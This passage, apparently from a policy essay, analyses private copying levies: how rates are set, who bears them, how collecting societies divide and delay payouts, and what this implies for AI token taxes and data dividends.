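Levy rates have differed more between countries than they should if every country were measuring the same harm. In the early 2010s, according to Poort, the levy on a music player with 32 gigabytes of storage ranged from €1.42 in Latvia to €22.52 in Hungary, and the levy on a blank CD from €0.009 in the Czech Republic to €0.35 in France. Luxembourg, Malta and Cyprus treated the harm as too small to compensate and charged nothing. Kretschmer concluded that no underlying idea of economic harm could explain such differences. This seems right, because copying on the same player would have had to do about sixteen times as much harm in Hungary as in Latvia.

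Rates this arbitrary are easy to contest. The €192 million that collecting societies were claiming on mobile phones in 2010 was based partly on tariffs like Germany's, which was €11 for each touchscreen phone. Kretschmer estimated that Nokia alone could owe nearly €20 million on the smartphones it sold in Germany that year. AppleInsider's *Apple raises iPhone, iPad prices in Germany to account for copyright levy* reports that Apple and other companies settled the German dispute by agreeing to pay €5 to €7 per device, roughly half the published tariff, with back payments on iPhones sold since 2008.

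In the Netherlands, a foundation called SONT sets the rates through bargaining. Its board has equal numbers from rightsholders and from the industries that pay, under an independent chair. SONT (2025) left every rate unchanged for 2026, by a majority vote. The EU court had not yet ruled on offline streaming copies, and SONT's research needed more measurements before it could support new rates. For 2025, SONT (2024) had also extended earlier rates, adding 8.5% for inflation to those from 2022. Even the 2022 review was narrow, mainly removing offline streaming copies after a Dutch appeal court had excluded them.

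An older Dutch decision shows that a rate can depend on things other than copying. In 2014 the government cut all tariffs by 30% on SONT's advice. The official explanation in Staatsblad (2014), the Dutch law gazette, mentions an EU ruling from that April, which barred countries from charging for copies made from illegal sources. It also mentions that far fewer sellers were evading the levy and fewer professional users were asking for refunds. Neither of these last two changes affects how much harm copying on a phone does. They matter if the negotiators start from a total and divide it among the devices on which they expect to collect. In that case, honest sellers had been making up for what dishonest ones didn't pay.

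Elsewhere, one side may announce a price on its own. The Austrian society austro mechana published a tariff that took effect in April 2026 and covers cloud storage for the first time. DORDA's *Storage Media Levy* lists charges from €0.60 to €9 per customer per quarter, depending on capacity. The provider would pay €9 a year for a customer with one terabyte, whereas the Dutch levy on a phone is a single payment of €5.70. French rightsholders also want to count copies in the cloud. According to Musset's *Vos prochains smartphones, tablettes et ordinateurs devraient coûter bien plus cher* (2026), this and a proposed levy on computers could bring in nearly €100 million more a year.

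Poland's ministry instead proposed a levy of 1% of the retail price of phones, tablets, laptops and televisions, in a draft that Poland Insight's *Digital Poland Association* (2026) described in January. A percentage is simple to apply, but an expensive phone does not necessarily hold more copied music than a cheap one.

The ban on charging businesses has led to lawsuits. A German computer maker, bluechip, disputed the levy on machines it sold to commercial customers between 2014 and 2017. A Munich court ordered it to pay in 2023, on the presumption that people also make private copies on office computers. *ECJ Clarifies Rules On Copyright Levies For Tech Retailers* (Lennox, 2026) reported the EU court's decision on 15 January 2026, twelve years after the first of those sales. Wolters Kluwer's *Exemptions and compensation schemes for commercial users* explains that a country may use such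 a presumption if business buyers can get an exemption or a refund without excessive difficulty. For example, a dealer might collect a written declaration from each business customer, provided it can be checked. *Padawan* still protects businesses, but they have to complete paperwork to avoid the levy or get it refunded.

### Who pays the levy in practice

Legislators usually make the manufacturer or importer liable for the levy but expect consumers to bear the cost. The German industry association Bitkom writes in its *Guidelines Copyright Levies* that the legislature meant the levy as a tax on consumers, which manufacturers would build into their prices. CISAC also treats consumers as the payers when it calculates what levies cost a household. Poland's levy on smartphones, laptops and drives took effect on 13 November 2026 (iMagazine, *Opłata reprograficzna na smartfony i laptopy weszła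 w życie. Ile realnie dopłacimy?*, 2026). On the same day, Jaroszewski (2026) wrote in *Podatek od smartfonów już jest. Właśnie wszedł w życie* that in theory consumers would not pay it, but suggested everyone knew that in practice they would.

None of this is evidence about prices. Kretschmer looked for such evidence in an April 2011 study that the UK Intellectual Property Office commissioned and a public research council supported. Unusually for this field, neither the device makers nor the collecting societies paid for it.

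The study covered two HP printers (the Officejet 4500 and the LaserJet M1132), three versions of Apple's iPod Touch, and three tablets. Kretschmer chose 20 countries, including the four that supplied about three quarters of EU levy revenue, several of their neighbours, and some countries with no levy. For each product he took the lowest new price, including VAT, from price comparison sites and Google's product search. He checked the levy rates with HP and Apple. The table gives the levy and online price for two of the products in seven of the countries.

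| Country | Officejet levy | Officejet price | 64 GB iPod Touch levy | 64 GB iPod Touch price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €12.00 | €68 | none | €299 |
| Spain | €7.95 | €69 | €3.15 | €319 |
| Belgium | €4.70 | €89 | €3.00 | €379 |
| France | none | €73 | €15.00 | €353 |
| Sweden | none | €101 | €19.40 | €459 |
| Norway | none | €120 | none | €406 |
| UK | none | €68 | none | €301 |

The Officejet cost the same in Germany, where the levy was €12, as in Britain, where there was none. After VAT and the levy, HP and the retailer received €47 from a German sale and €57 from a British one. Kretschmer calculated the correlation between the price and the total of levy and VAT across all 20 countries. It was 0.29 for the printer and 0.84 for the iPod, where 0 would mean that prices and charges are unrelated and 1 that they rise in perfect step. Kretschmer interprets this to mean that printer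 makers faced too much competition to raise prices and absorbed the levy, while Apple could pass its costs on. Kretschmer also used tablets to test whether levies delay new products. They apparently don't, since the first iPad went on sale on the same day in Britain, France and Germany.

The 0.84 correlation is weaker evidence about levies than it seems, because most of the charge is VAT. In Sweden, VAT came to €88 and the levy to €19. Shop prices include VAT, so countries with high VAT will tend to have high prices regardless of the levy. Kretschmer's table also lists the levy separately, and the correlation between the levy alone and the iPod's price is only about 0.47. Excluding Sweden, where many things cost more, as they do in Norway, lowers it to about 0.2. For the Officejet, the correlation is about −0.2, so the printer was if anything slightly cheaper where the levy was higher.

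The LaserJet doesn't fit the pattern very well either. It cost €174 in Germany, where the levy was €40, and €144 in Britain, so German buyers may have borne most of the charge. Yet Belgium had the highest levy, nearly €57, and an online price of only €131. Perhaps Belgian sellers accepted much lower margins, or perhaps the cheapest seller had not paid the levy. Comparing countries in a single month can't settle this, because they also differ in income, retail competition and much else.

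Apple raised its German prices on 1 January 2016, after the settlement. AppAdvice's *New copyright fees mean iPhones and iPads are now more expensive* (2016) put the increases at roughly €5 for iPhones and €8 for iPads, while AppleInsider put them at just under €6 and about €7. With German VAT of 19%, a €5 levy adds €5.95 to the shop price and a €7 levy adds €8.33. If phones carried the lower rate and tablets the higher one, Apple passed on roughly the full levy. These are list prices for one premium brand, and other shops may have charged less, but they support Kretschmer's view of Apple better than his correlation does because they show what happened in one country when its levy changed.

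Apple's shareholders probably bore most of the back payments, because Apple could not bill people who had bought an iPhone in 2009, and a debt from past sales does not change the most profitable price for a new phone. A levy that is disputed in court for years may therefore fall on a different group from the one the legislature intended.

Finland pays compensation out of the state budget, as DIGITALEUROPE notes, and Norway did the same in 2011. Taxpayers then bear the cost whether or not they copy anything.

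### Who would bear a token tax

Suppose a token tax adds 10% to the customer's bill, and a model costs its supplier $2 per million tokens to run. If several suppliers offer models that customers regard as interchangeable, competition pushes the price down to about $2. Suppliers then have no margin to absorb the tax, so the price rises to about $2.20 and customers pay all of it.

A supplier without close rivals can charge more, say $6. Suppose that raising this price by 1% would reduce its sales by 1.5%. The amount of tax it passes on depends on how customers respond to higher prices. They may stay equally sensitive to price, or they may grow more sensitive as the price rises, until nobody buys at $10.

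| Market | Price before | Price with tax | Supplier keeps | Customers' share of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close competition | $2.00 | $2.20 | $2.00 | 100% |
| One supplier, customers equally sensitive at every price | $6.00 | $6.60 | $6.00 | 100% |
| One supplier, customers more sensitive at higher prices | $6.00 | $6.10 | $5.55 | 18% |

Market power makes it possible for the AI company to bear most of the tax, but doesn't guarantee it. A finance ministry could not easily predict which result it would get, because the $6 price and the 1.5% response are the same in both single-supplier cases before the tax. The burden would probably also differ between models. Users of a freely available model would pay nearly the whole tax because many companies can run it, while the developer of a model with no good substitute might have to pay part of it.

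Kretschmer's finding that sellers absorbed the printer levy where competition was strongest seems to contradict the first row of the table. Another factor he lists, whether a charge applies to every seller or only to some, probably explains this. Germany's levy did not apply to printers sold in Britain or Luxembourg, and a manufacturer that wants similar prices across Europe cannot add €12 in one country. A token tax based on the customer's location would also apply to foreign suppliers, at least those that comply. But the bill now before the US House of Representatives would charge only major AI companies, so smaller suppliers could undercut them, forcing them to absorb some of the tax or lose customers.

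### When the customer is a business

Tom Steyer's campaign says his token tax would spare consumers, but they could still pay it through higher prices even if they don't get the bill. An accounting firm that charges $1,000 for a job and uses $50 of tokens would owe $5 more under a 10% tax. If its competitors all use as much AI, they face the same increase, and the price rises to about $1,005. The client pays the increase and may pass it on to its own customers. If some competitors do the work with staff instead, the firm may have to absorb the $5 or use less AI, which is what some supporters of such taxes want.

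Taxes on business inputs can also pile up. Suppose a company buys $100 of tokens, pays $10 in tax, builds them into an AI service and sells it for $220. If the 10% tax applies again, the customer pays another $22, part of which is tax on the earlier tax. A company that runs its own model and sells the same service would owe tax only once, so the tax would favour large companies that do everything themselves. Value-added tax avoids this by refunding the tax businesses pay on their inputs. Irwin and colleagues' exemption for sales between businesses would also avoid it, but someone would have to decide whether a freelancer's AI subscription, for example, is for work, and the bluechip case suggests this can take a long time.

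### Would a rate tied to profit be easier to set?

A tax on profit gives a supplier no reason to raise its price. If the supplier earns the most by charging $6, it will still earn the most at $6 when the government takes a fifth of its profit, because four fifths of the largest possible profit is more than four fifths of a smaller one. Its shareholders therefore bear the tax rather than its customers, at least until the tax changes how much companies invest.

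A charge on profits doesn't require anyone to estimate harm, but a company can affect whether it owes anything by choosing when its profits appear. Suppose a company buys $60 billion of chips, uses them for six years, and earns $15 billion a year before counting their cost. If it spreads the cost over six years, it reports a profit of $5 billion every year. If it spreads the cost over three, it reports a loss of $5 billion in each of the first three years and a profit of $15 billion in each of the next three. The total profit is $30 billion either way. A charge on profits above $10 billion a year, in the style of a windfall clause, would collect nothing in the first case. In the second, it would apply to $5 billion in each of the last three years, or $15 billion in total.

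A profit-based rate still poses a measurement problem, but it relies on accounts that auditors can check rather than on estimates of which albums someone would have bought. Chips have invoices, for example, and a law can fix the number of years over which companies must write them off. The advantage shrinks if the law taxes only the "windfall", defined as profit beyond what a company would normally have earned. Officials would then have to estimate what would have happened without the AI boom, and companies could dispute that estimate much as manufacturers dispute the harm from private copying.

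## How is the money divided among the people entitled to it?

A collecting society that receives levy money has to decide how much each songwriter, singer and record company should get. Nobody tracks which songs people copy at home, so societies rely on available figures, such as record sales and radio play.

Surveys are a poor guide to how often individual songs are copied. In the 12,011 Canadian interviews that Kretschmer cites, a song that only 650 Canadians had copied would probably not have come up. Even the total number of copies is uncertain. According to the Copyright Board of Canada's *Private Copying 2008-2009* (2008), the collecting body assumed 47 tracks per disc, which implied 2.1 billion copies on CDs in a year, but its own survey had found about 700 million.

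Distribution keys usually divide the pool first among groups, such as authors and performers, and then divide each group's money among individual works.

### From pool to person in Canada

Canada gives 58.2% of its levy to authors (songwriters and their music publishers), 23.8% to performers and 18% to makers (record producers). The Copyright Board of Canada kept these percentages when it renewed the levy in November 2025, since nobody had asked for a change. CIMA's *Copyright Board of Canada Certifies Private Copying Tariffs For 2015 and 2016* (2015), a notice from a music trade body, lists the same percentages for a decade earlier.

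The 2008 decision shows how the Board calculates such figures, though its results then were slightly different. The Board multiplied what each group earned from an ordinary music CD by the share of copied music for which the group could claim.

| Group | Earnings per music CD | Share of copied music that qualifies | Qualifying earnings | Share of the levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | $1.07 | 96% | $1.02 | 60.1% |
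| Performers | $1.28 | 30% | $0.38 | 22.6% |
| Makers | $1.28 | 23% | $0.29 | 17.3% |

If all the music had qualified, authors would have received 29% of the levy, and performers and makers 35% each. Authors actually received twice that share because Canadian law excludes most foreign performers and makers but very few foreign songwriters.

The pool is now small, at an estimated 370,000 Canadian dollars, based on the 1.274 million blank CDs that the collecting body's expert expected Canadians to buy in 2025. Outsiders have to estimate it because the collecting body has posted no financial information since 2017, according to a critic's blog post, Excess Copyright's *The Copyright Board Once Again Rubber Stamps the Zombie Blank Audio Recording* (2025). The collecting body deducts its running costs before dividing the money, under the tariff that the Copyright Board of Canada (2023) published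 as a proposal and later approved. Without that deduction, authors would get about $215,000, performers $88,000 and makers $67,000.

The performers' and makers' money goes to a society called Re:Sound. Under its *Distribution Rules* (2020), Re:Sound divides half the money according to radio play and half according to music sales. The logs of the public broadcaster, CBC, determine a part of the radio half proportional to CBC's audience, and commercial stations' logs determine the rest. If a Canadian singer's track accounts for 0.1% of the qualifying radio play and 0.02% of the qualifying sales, it earns $44 from the radio half of the performers' money and $8.80 from the sales half. The singer shares the total of $52.80 with any other performers on the recording.

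Neither airplay nor sales measures how much a recording is copied. If friends lend each other an old album and copy it, its singer receives nothing unless the album also gets airplay or new sales. A current hit earns levy money even if nobody copies it onto a CD.

Other countries divide their levies differently. In Kretschmer's figures for 2009, authors received 75% of the music levy money in Switzerland, half in France, 40% in the Netherlands and a third in Belgium. Copying habits can hardly differ that much between neighbours, so these shares probably reflect bargaining and legislation more than evidence about who loses from copying.

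### Two songwriters against 264,000 others

In the United States, the Audio Home Recording Act fixes each group's share of the royalties on digital recorders and blank media. A third of the money goes to a musical works fund, which songwriters and publishers split equally, and the rest goes mostly to record companies and featured artists. The Act leaves individual shares to the claimants. In the 1990s, the Copyright Office paid out on the claimants' terms if they all agreed, and a panel of arbitrators decided if even one disagreed.

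The Copyright Office's *Distribution of the 1992, 1993, and 1994 Musical Works Funds* (1997) describes the first such dispute, over about $355,500. Seven organisations, including the American songwriters' societies ASCAP and BMI, claimed on behalf of more than 264,000 songwriters and publishers and settled among themselves. Two songwriters, Eugene Curry and Alicia Carolyn Evelyn, refused to join and represented themselves. Curry had co-written songs for the singer Patti LaBelle, and Evelyn's works included "I Get the Sweetest Feeling", which Jackie Wilson recorded. An equal division would have given each songwriter or publisher about $1.35 for the three years.

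The law allowed the arbitrators to measure a song's use by record sales, by broadcasts and other transmissions, or both. The societies presented only sales data. No one proposed an alternative to their formula, and the arbitrators adopted it. The formula divides the number of song titles a claimant sold in a year by the total number sold. The data came from SoundScan, a company that collects sales records from shops' tills.

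The Copyright Arbitration Royalty Panel's *Report of the Arbitration Panel*, from a later round of the dispute, gives the full calculation for 1995. Americans bought 615.8 million albums that year. The societies assumed ten songs per album and added 98.8 million singles, for a total of 6.257 billion titles. Curry's songs accounted for 123,042 of these, nearly half from one song on a LaBelle album. His share was therefore 0.001966%.

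Curry objected that he and Evelyn had to prove their sales while the societies took whatever was left. The Register of Copyrights, who reviewed the decision, replied that the societies represented everyone else, so the remainder had to be theirs. The arithmetic is right, but it meant the arbitrators never examined how the societies would divide the money among their 264,000 claimants. Evelyn complained that the sales data left out record clubs and that the panel had ignored radio play.

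The Register made one correction in Curry's favor, roughly doubling his publishing company's percentages. The panel had reduced the company's share because Curry had only co-written the songs, although it had no evidence that the company held less than all the publishing rights. In the end Curry was entitled to $10.90 and Evelyn to $0.13.

Both appealed, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1998. Evelyn then petitioned the Supreme Court, as did James Cannings, a third claimant who had lost his place in the case before the arbitration began. The Court declined to hear them in 1999 and then refused to reconsider. The government asked for its costs, and the appeals court ordered Evelyn and Cannings to pay them, so Evelyn, whose share was 13 cents, almost certainly lost money. She may have cared more about the method of dividing the money, which would also determine her share in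 later years.

Curry and Evelyn soon filed claims again, for the 1995 to 1998 funds. The Copyright Office's *Distribution of 1995, 1996, 1997, and 1998 Digital Audio Recording Technology Royalties* (2001) explains that the Office combined the four years so that there would be enough money to pay for an arbitration. This time each songwriter claimed 1% of the funds. Curry reasoned that he was one person, and that one was the lowest number that could apply to him. The panel pointed out that if each of the thousands of claimants received 1%, the total would exceed 100%. Curry also said he had sold at least 300,000 units, but he produced no evidence, even after the Office ordered him to.

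The panel applied the same formula as before. It awarded Curry 0.001966% of both the writers' and the publishers' money for 1995 and 0.001027% for 1997. Evelyn received 0.000614% of the writers' money for 1995, 0.000130% for 1997 and 0.000144% for 1998. The Librarian of Congress, who made the final decision before any appeal to the courts, adopted these figures in 2001.

These shares were tiny, even though the method favored both songwriters. It gave them full credit for songs they had only co-written. It also assumed ten songs per album, and a larger number would have lowered their shares by increasing the total by which the panel divided their sales. Canada's Board used 15 tracks per CD in 2008. With that figure, Curry's share for 1995 would have been about 0.0013%, a third lower.

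Curry was still making claims two decades later, this time to money for sound recordings from 2008 and 2010. By then, royalty judges had replaced the arbitrators. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Distribution of Digital Audio Recording Royalty Funds* (2020) records that the judges dismissed him and gave the remaining money to a collective that said it represented over 440,000 featured artists and 16,000 labels.

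### What rough shares do to small claimants

Kretschmer reported in 2011 that levies paid recording artists less than €0.01 per album. The figure seems to rest on the accounts of six Belgian music authors, obtained by Younison, a European artists' lobby. The most successful had sold 650,000 albums and received €582 from the levy, about a tenth of a cent per album. Another had sold 106,000 and received €27, less than the €35 paid to one who had sold 35,000.

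This evidence covers only six people, whose accounts a lobby group obtained. The statements came from SABAM, a songwriters' and publishers' society, so they do not show what anyone earned as a singer or musician. Some of the albums had probably sold abroad, since Younison's descriptions mention American and British charts. If the sales figures are worldwide, dividing a Belgian levy by them makes the payment per album look too small. Even so, all six payments were so small that correcting for foreign sales would probably not make them a meaningful income. The levy was less than 0.7% of each author's income from SABAM, although it made up 4% of the society's revenue.

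A more accurate distribution key would not have helped most of these people, because the pool was too small for the number of people sharing it. Evelyn's songs had 38,424 sales in 1995. In a market of that year's size, she would have needed about 3.5 million sales a year to receive $100 from the first three years' fund.

Sampling causes a different problem, because it makes small incomes erratic. Canadian commercial stations once had to supply Re:Sound with logs for only 14 days a year. If a station picked those days at random, a song it played on ten days of the year would have about a two-in-three chance of missing all of them and earning nothing. If the song did appear, each logged play would count as 26. A hit played every day would be counted about right whichever days the station picked. Re:Sound has since obtained logs for all 365 days, which removes this problem for radio play, though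 the logs still don't measure copying.

The societies defend rough methods by arguing that exact ones would cost too much. In the US dispute, they told the Copyright Arbitration Royalty Panel that they used only sales data to keep costs down, given how little money was at stake. The panel agreed that it would be wasteful to make every claimant prove the sales of every work, and cited a 1985 appeals court ruling that such a requirement would discourage settlements.

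This defence is convincing for the American fund. To calculate Curry's and Evelyn's shares, the societies had to search catalogues for their songs and look up the sales of each recording. If a clerk on $20 an hour had spent five minutes on each of the 264,000 claimants, the work would have cost $1.67 per person, more than the average payment. The defence is less convincing for a levy like France's, which raises about €250 million a year and could pay for much better measurement. Also, while everyone gains from low costs, the errors mainly hurt people whose work others copy but rarely buy or broadcast.

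### Who is left out across borders

Under Canada's levy, an American who writes and records a song can claim money as its writer but not as its singer. Songwriters qualify if Canadian copyright protects their work, as it does for people from nearly every country. Under Re:Sound's rules, performers qualify only if they were Canadian citizens or permanent residents when they made the recording, and a similar rule applies to record companies.

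The Government of Canada's *Copyright Act* (1985) lets a minister make performers and record companies from another country eligible for levy payments if that country gives Canadians substantially equivalent benefits. Re:Sound's rules mention no country that has qualified for the levy this way. They do show that Canada can extend other payments to foreign recordings, since American recordings have qualified for royalties under all of Re:Sound's broadcasting and public performance tariffs since July 2020.

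The exclusion covers most of the music that Canadians copy. In 2008 the Board found that eligible performers accounted for 30% of this music and eligible makers for 23%. The Board reduced the earnings on which it based the levy from $3.63 per music CD to $1.70 instead of giving the foreigners' share to Canadians, so most of the benefit went to whoever would otherwise have paid a higher levy.

Levy payments can cross borders without reciprocity, as they have in Europe. In Kretschmer's 2009 survey, Britain and Ireland had no levy, but their collecting societies still received money from sister societies in countries that had one.

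### Paying by contribution or by head

A data dividend would pay people whose writing, pictures or other data helped to train a model. Like any plan that pays people for their contribution to AI, it would need a distribution key. Its designers would have one advantage over levy collectors, because a developer can record what it used for training. But that record would not show how much each document added to the model's value, and a model learns from so many documents at once that there may be no single correct answer.

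The fund would have to divide the money using a stand-in, such as the number of words. Suppose it has $1 billion to distribute for a model trained on 10 trillion words. A 100,000-word novel would earn $10. The novelist might argue that a word in an edited book is worth ten times as much as a word in an online forum. If books are a small part of the total, accepting that argument would raise the novelist's payment to nearly $100 and slightly reduce payments for other kinds of work. Programmers and news publishers would have similar arguments for their own work. Paying by the word would also reward anyone who published huge amounts of machine-written text, unless officials could detect and exclude it.

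The American disputes suggest that small shares would not keep people from making claims. A data dividend might have hundreds of millions of claimants, and a few as persistent as Curry and Evelyn could hold up payments if the law let every claimant contest the whole division. The Copyright Office limited the delay by paying out the uncontested money while the second dispute continued, and an AI fund could do the same.

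A flat payment needs only a list of eligible people. Officials would still have to decide whether to include children, prisoners, recent arrivals and citizens living abroad, but they would not have to value anyone's work. Curry's argument that he was one person failed when the money was divided according to sales, but it is a good basis for a flat payment. Even then, his claim to one share in a hundred would have been too large, because there were over 264,000 claimants.

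Equal shares work best when the recipients are people. Curry also claimed for his publishing company, Tajai Music. If the American fund had paid each claimant the same amount, songwriters could have collected more by setting up several companies. The same could happen to an AI fund that paid every "creator" or "data owner" equally. Collecting extra shares would be much harder if the fund paid each resident equally, because one person would have to pass as two.

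A flat payment gives up any link to contribution or loss. A novelist whose books helped to train a model would receive the same as someone who never published a word, and an illustrator who lost most of her clients to AI would get no more than an engineer whose pay rose because of it. A government would also struggle to present the payment as compensation, since it would overpay people who had lost nothing and underpay those who had lost a lot.

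The lost incentive to create matters less. Kretschmer thought levy payments were unlikely to affect whether authors wrote new music, and a data dividend that paid $10 for a novel would not persuade many people to write one. Larger payments might, but they would also give people more reason to fight over how the money is divided.

National AI funds would probably exclude foreigners more thoroughly than Canada's levy does. The Sanders plan, for example, would give shares in AI companies to Americans, although people worldwide use these companies' models and wrote the text that trained them. Canada at least lowered its levy to account for the performers it would not pay. But a national fund that took half of a company's shares would also take half of the value it earned from customers abroad and distribute it at home.

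Reciprocity would do little to change this, because most countries have no large AI company and so could offer nothing similar in return. The money would spread more widely if each country charged a token tax on its own residents' use of AI, but countries where people spend little on AI would still raise very little.

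## How much is lost or delayed before it is paid out?

Rightsholders receive less money than importers pay in, and they often wait years for it. Part of the difference goes on running costs, such as staff, software and lawyers. Another part is paid late because a collecting society holds it until a dispute ends or missing data arrive. The rest belongs to people the society can't identify or find, and they may never get it.

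Critics of levies sometimes confuse money lost before payout with losses to the wider economy. EDRi, a European digital rights group, says in its undated leaflet *Private copying levies* that a large portion of levy money goes on administration. It cites a loss of 51.2 cents per euro collected, which its own footnote describes as a loss to the economy. Such a loss can include purchases that people gave up because the levy raised prices, and collecting societies never received that money. The societies' own accounts show much lower running costs.

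### Costs at two stages

In most countries with a levy, one society collects the money and passes it to others, which pay the individual authors, performers and producers. *Private Copying Global Study* (Wijminga, Margerard and colleagues, 2020), a survey written for the societies, describes this arrangement. The collector and the society that pays the individual both have to cover their costs, so the collector's costs alone understate how much is lost before the money is paid out.

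The Netherlands publishes enough data to trace the money through both stages. The *Rapport Toezicht Financiën 2024* (2026) from CvTA, the Dutch supervisor of collecting societies, shows that Stichting de Thuiskopie collected €32.8 million in 2024 and spent €1.95 million, or 6.0%, on collecting the levy, managing the money and passing it on. This does not include the cost of paying individuals.

The same spending was 8.0% of payouts. In 2023 the figure was only 4.9%, because Thuiskopie paid out old reserves that year while its costs hardly changed. A ratio based on payouts rises when a society delays payment and falls when it clears a backlog, so it is a poor guide to efficiency in any single year.

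The next deduction varies a lot. Norma, which pays performers, had running costs of 16.3% of its payouts in 2024. Norma's *Jaarverslag 2024* (2025) explains that its members wanted a fine-grained distribution key because they do very different kinds of work and many may contribute to one film. The system that applies this key is expensive to build and maintain.

Writers pay less. Lira's *Jaarverslag 2025* reports a deduction of 4% for both 2024 and 2025, half the earlier rate. Lira set it that low because it had plenty of reserves, and it made a loss of €250,000 in 2025. Its costs in 2024 were 6.5% of payouts, according to CvTA, and it can keep the deduction below its costs only while its reserves last.

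The accounts of Stemra (2026), which pays composers, lyricists and music publishers for copies of their work, look worse. Its costs rose from €5.9 million in 2023 to €7.5 million in 2025 while its payouts fell from €46.0 million to €39.1 million, so costs went from 12.8% of payouts to 19.3%. Most of this has little to do with levies, since Stemra also collects for online music and other uses. Buma/Stemra's *Adminfees distributiejaar 2024* lists a fee of only 9% on one category of home-copying money.

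Suppose Thuiskopie collects €100 and keeps €6 for its costs. A writer paid through Lira would receive about €90 of the remaining €94, and a composer charged the 9% fee would receive about €86. If levy money costs Norma as much to handle as its other income, a performer would receive about €81. Together, the two stages would take between a tenth and a fifth of the money.

A national total can hide the second deduction. Dutch societies spent €71.3 million in 2024, which CvTA reports as 11.3% of their collections. But those collections include €70.5 million that some societies received from others, so the same euro can be counted twice. Excluding that €70.5 million raises the figure to 12.7%.

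Figures from other countries also depend on what they include:

| Body | Running costs | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Thuiskopie, 2024 | 6.0% of collections | Collecting the Dutch levy and passing it to other societies |
| Norma, 2024 | 16.3% of payouts | Paying performers, from levies and other income |
| Stemra, 2025 | 19.3% of payouts | All its work for composers, lyricists and publishers |
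| CFC, 2025 | 2.25% of levy money received | Its own fee for paying French press publishers |
| GEMA, 2025 | 14.1% of income | All its work for German music authors and publishers |

The French fee is nominally 3%, but CFC charges it on what remains after setting aside the quarter for cultural spending, which is not a running cost. Copie France also deducts its collection costs before the money reaches CFC, so the 3% does not include them.

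The German figure of 14.1% is a poor measure of the levy's costs because it mostly reflects the cost of licensing concerts, online services and broadcasts. "Claims for remuneration", the category that should contain levy money, makes up only 4% of income in GEMA's *Annual Report 2025 at a glance*.

None of these ratios includes the costs of the companies that pay the levy. Wijminga and colleagues list 16 countries where an exporter that has already paid the levy must claim it back, usually with proof that the goods left the country. The exporter's staff do that work, so its cost doesn't appear in a collecting society's accounts.

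### Why the money is late

In 2009 the Italian authorities dissolved IMAIE, a collecting society that was supposed to pay performers their share of levies and other royalties, because it had left large sums undistributed. A successor, Nuovo IMAIE, took over in 2010. At the time, no binding EU rule fixed how quickly a collecting society had to pay.

Directive 2014/26 requires a collecting society to pay rightsholders within nine months of the end of the financial year in which it collected the money, or within six months of receipt if the money came from another society. Money that Thuiskopie collects in January 2024 can therefore reach a performer in March 2026 without anyone missing a deadline.

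A society may also pay later if it has "objective reasons", such as missing data on who used a work or trouble identifying the owner. Under the Dutch version of the rules, the society must show that the problem isn't its own fault. According to CvTA, Dutch societies paid out an average of 82% of the money they collected in 2022 within the nine months.

Thuiskopie is much further behind. At the end of 2024 it held €70.6 million, more than twice what it had collected that year. About €30 million of this was new and still within the deadline, but €40.4 million dated from 2021 to 2023. That included €17.7 million from 2021, roughly two fifths of that year's collections.

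Hiring more staff would not release most of this money. Thuiskopie has had no final formula for dividing the money between the main groups of rightsholders since 2021, so it holds back 20% of what it collects in case the shares change. It keeps a further reserve because of continuing legal disputes over collection. Thuiskopie did not release the 20% held back from 2019 and 2020 until late 2023, and SEKAM Video, a society for video producers, passed on its share in early 2024.

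The delay is expensive. At an interest rate of 3%, €70.6 million would earn €2.1 million a year, slightly more than Thuiskopie spends on running the scheme. Rightsholders don't lose all of this if Thuiskopie earns interest on the money and uses that interest for them. But interest in 2026 is little help to a songwriter who needs to pay the rent in 2022, and the overhead ratio doesn't reflect the delay.

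Even small reserves can be held for years. In 2025 CFC released €40,797 that it had set aside in 2019 from payments for 2018. If prices rose by 2% a year over those six years, the money would have lost about 11% of its purchasing power.

### Money without a known owner

Unpaid balances also include money that a society can't match to anyone. Under the directive, a society has three years from the end of the year of collection to find the owners. If it has made a proper effort, it may then treat the money as undistributable, and its members' meeting decides how to use it. Disputed money can stay in reserve longer.

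The balances rarely separate money not yet matched to an owner from money that is merely late, but the societies' explanations suggest some of the causes. At the end of 2024, Stemra and Buma, which handles performance and broadcasting rights in music, still held about €14 million from 2021. They told CvTA that more than one person had claimed the same money, and that they had lacked data from others and the capacity to process it. VEVAM, the directors' society, still had €1.6 million from 2021, partly for works it could not identify.

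Norma lacks good data on which performances people use, so it asks performers to submit claims and checks them before paying. It pays only about 65% of its money within the deadlines. It has sped up its payments, keeps reminding performers to claim, and is trying to persuade users to release their data. Without that data, a claims system is probably the only workable choice, but it favours performers who know Norma exists and keep records of their work.

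### What happens when a levy shrinks

A scheme needs an office, a payment system and some staff even if it collects very little. If these fixed costs are F, revenue is R, and handling each euro adds a cost of v, the overhead ratio (running costs divided by revenue) is F/R + v.

Suppose F is €2 million and v is 5%. If revenue is €30 million, the fixed cost takes 6.7% of it and the ratio is 11.7%. If revenue falls to €3 million, the fixed cost takes 66.7% and the ratio is 71.7%. Below about €2.1 million, the scheme spends more than it collects.

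Something similar happened on a small scale to STAP, which distributes home-copying money to Dutch audio producers. Its income fell from €8.6 million in 2023 to €2.6 million in 2024, mainly because a large one-off payment for music on a video platform did not recur. Its costs rose from €326,000 to €379,000, and its overhead ratio rose from 3.8% to 14.4%. Had costs stayed the same, the ratio would still have risen to 12.4%. CvTA notes that societies usually can't cut spending on staff, offices and software quickly when income drops.

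Revenue from Canada's levy has been shrinking for two decades. The Canadian Private Copying Collective (CPCC), which collects the levy, told Parliament that annual revenue had fallen from $38 million in 2004 to less than $3 million in 2016 (openparliament.ca). In the Copyright Board of Canada's *Tariffs of levies to be collected by CPCC in 2020 and 2021* (2019), the CPCC's expert projected $0.7 million for 2021. By 2025 the pool was an estimated $370,000.

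No organisation could pay a $2 million fixed cost out of that income, so the CPCC has presumably cut its spending or found other ways to cover it. But costs can't shrink in proportion to revenue indefinitely. With v still at 5%, keeping the ratio at 11.7% would require a fixed cost of about $25,000 a year, which would not pay for one full-time employee.

The CPCC also has to prove every few years that Canadians still copy music onto CDs. For the 2025 to 2027 tariff, it filed its proposal in October 2023 and later submitted a consumer survey, retail sales data and evidence from its director, a consultant and an economist. The Copyright Board of Canada approved the tariff in November 2025, more than ten months into the period it covers.

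The CPCC's current spending is hard to establish because, as the blog Excess Copyright complains, it has published no figures since 2017. The blog's author opposes the levy and argued in court on behalf of retailers against extending it to devices. Without those figures, musicians cannot check how much of a very small pool goes on running costs. The CPCC did give the Copyright Board of Canada a statement about its finances in 2019, but the published decision contains no figure for the CPCC's expenses.

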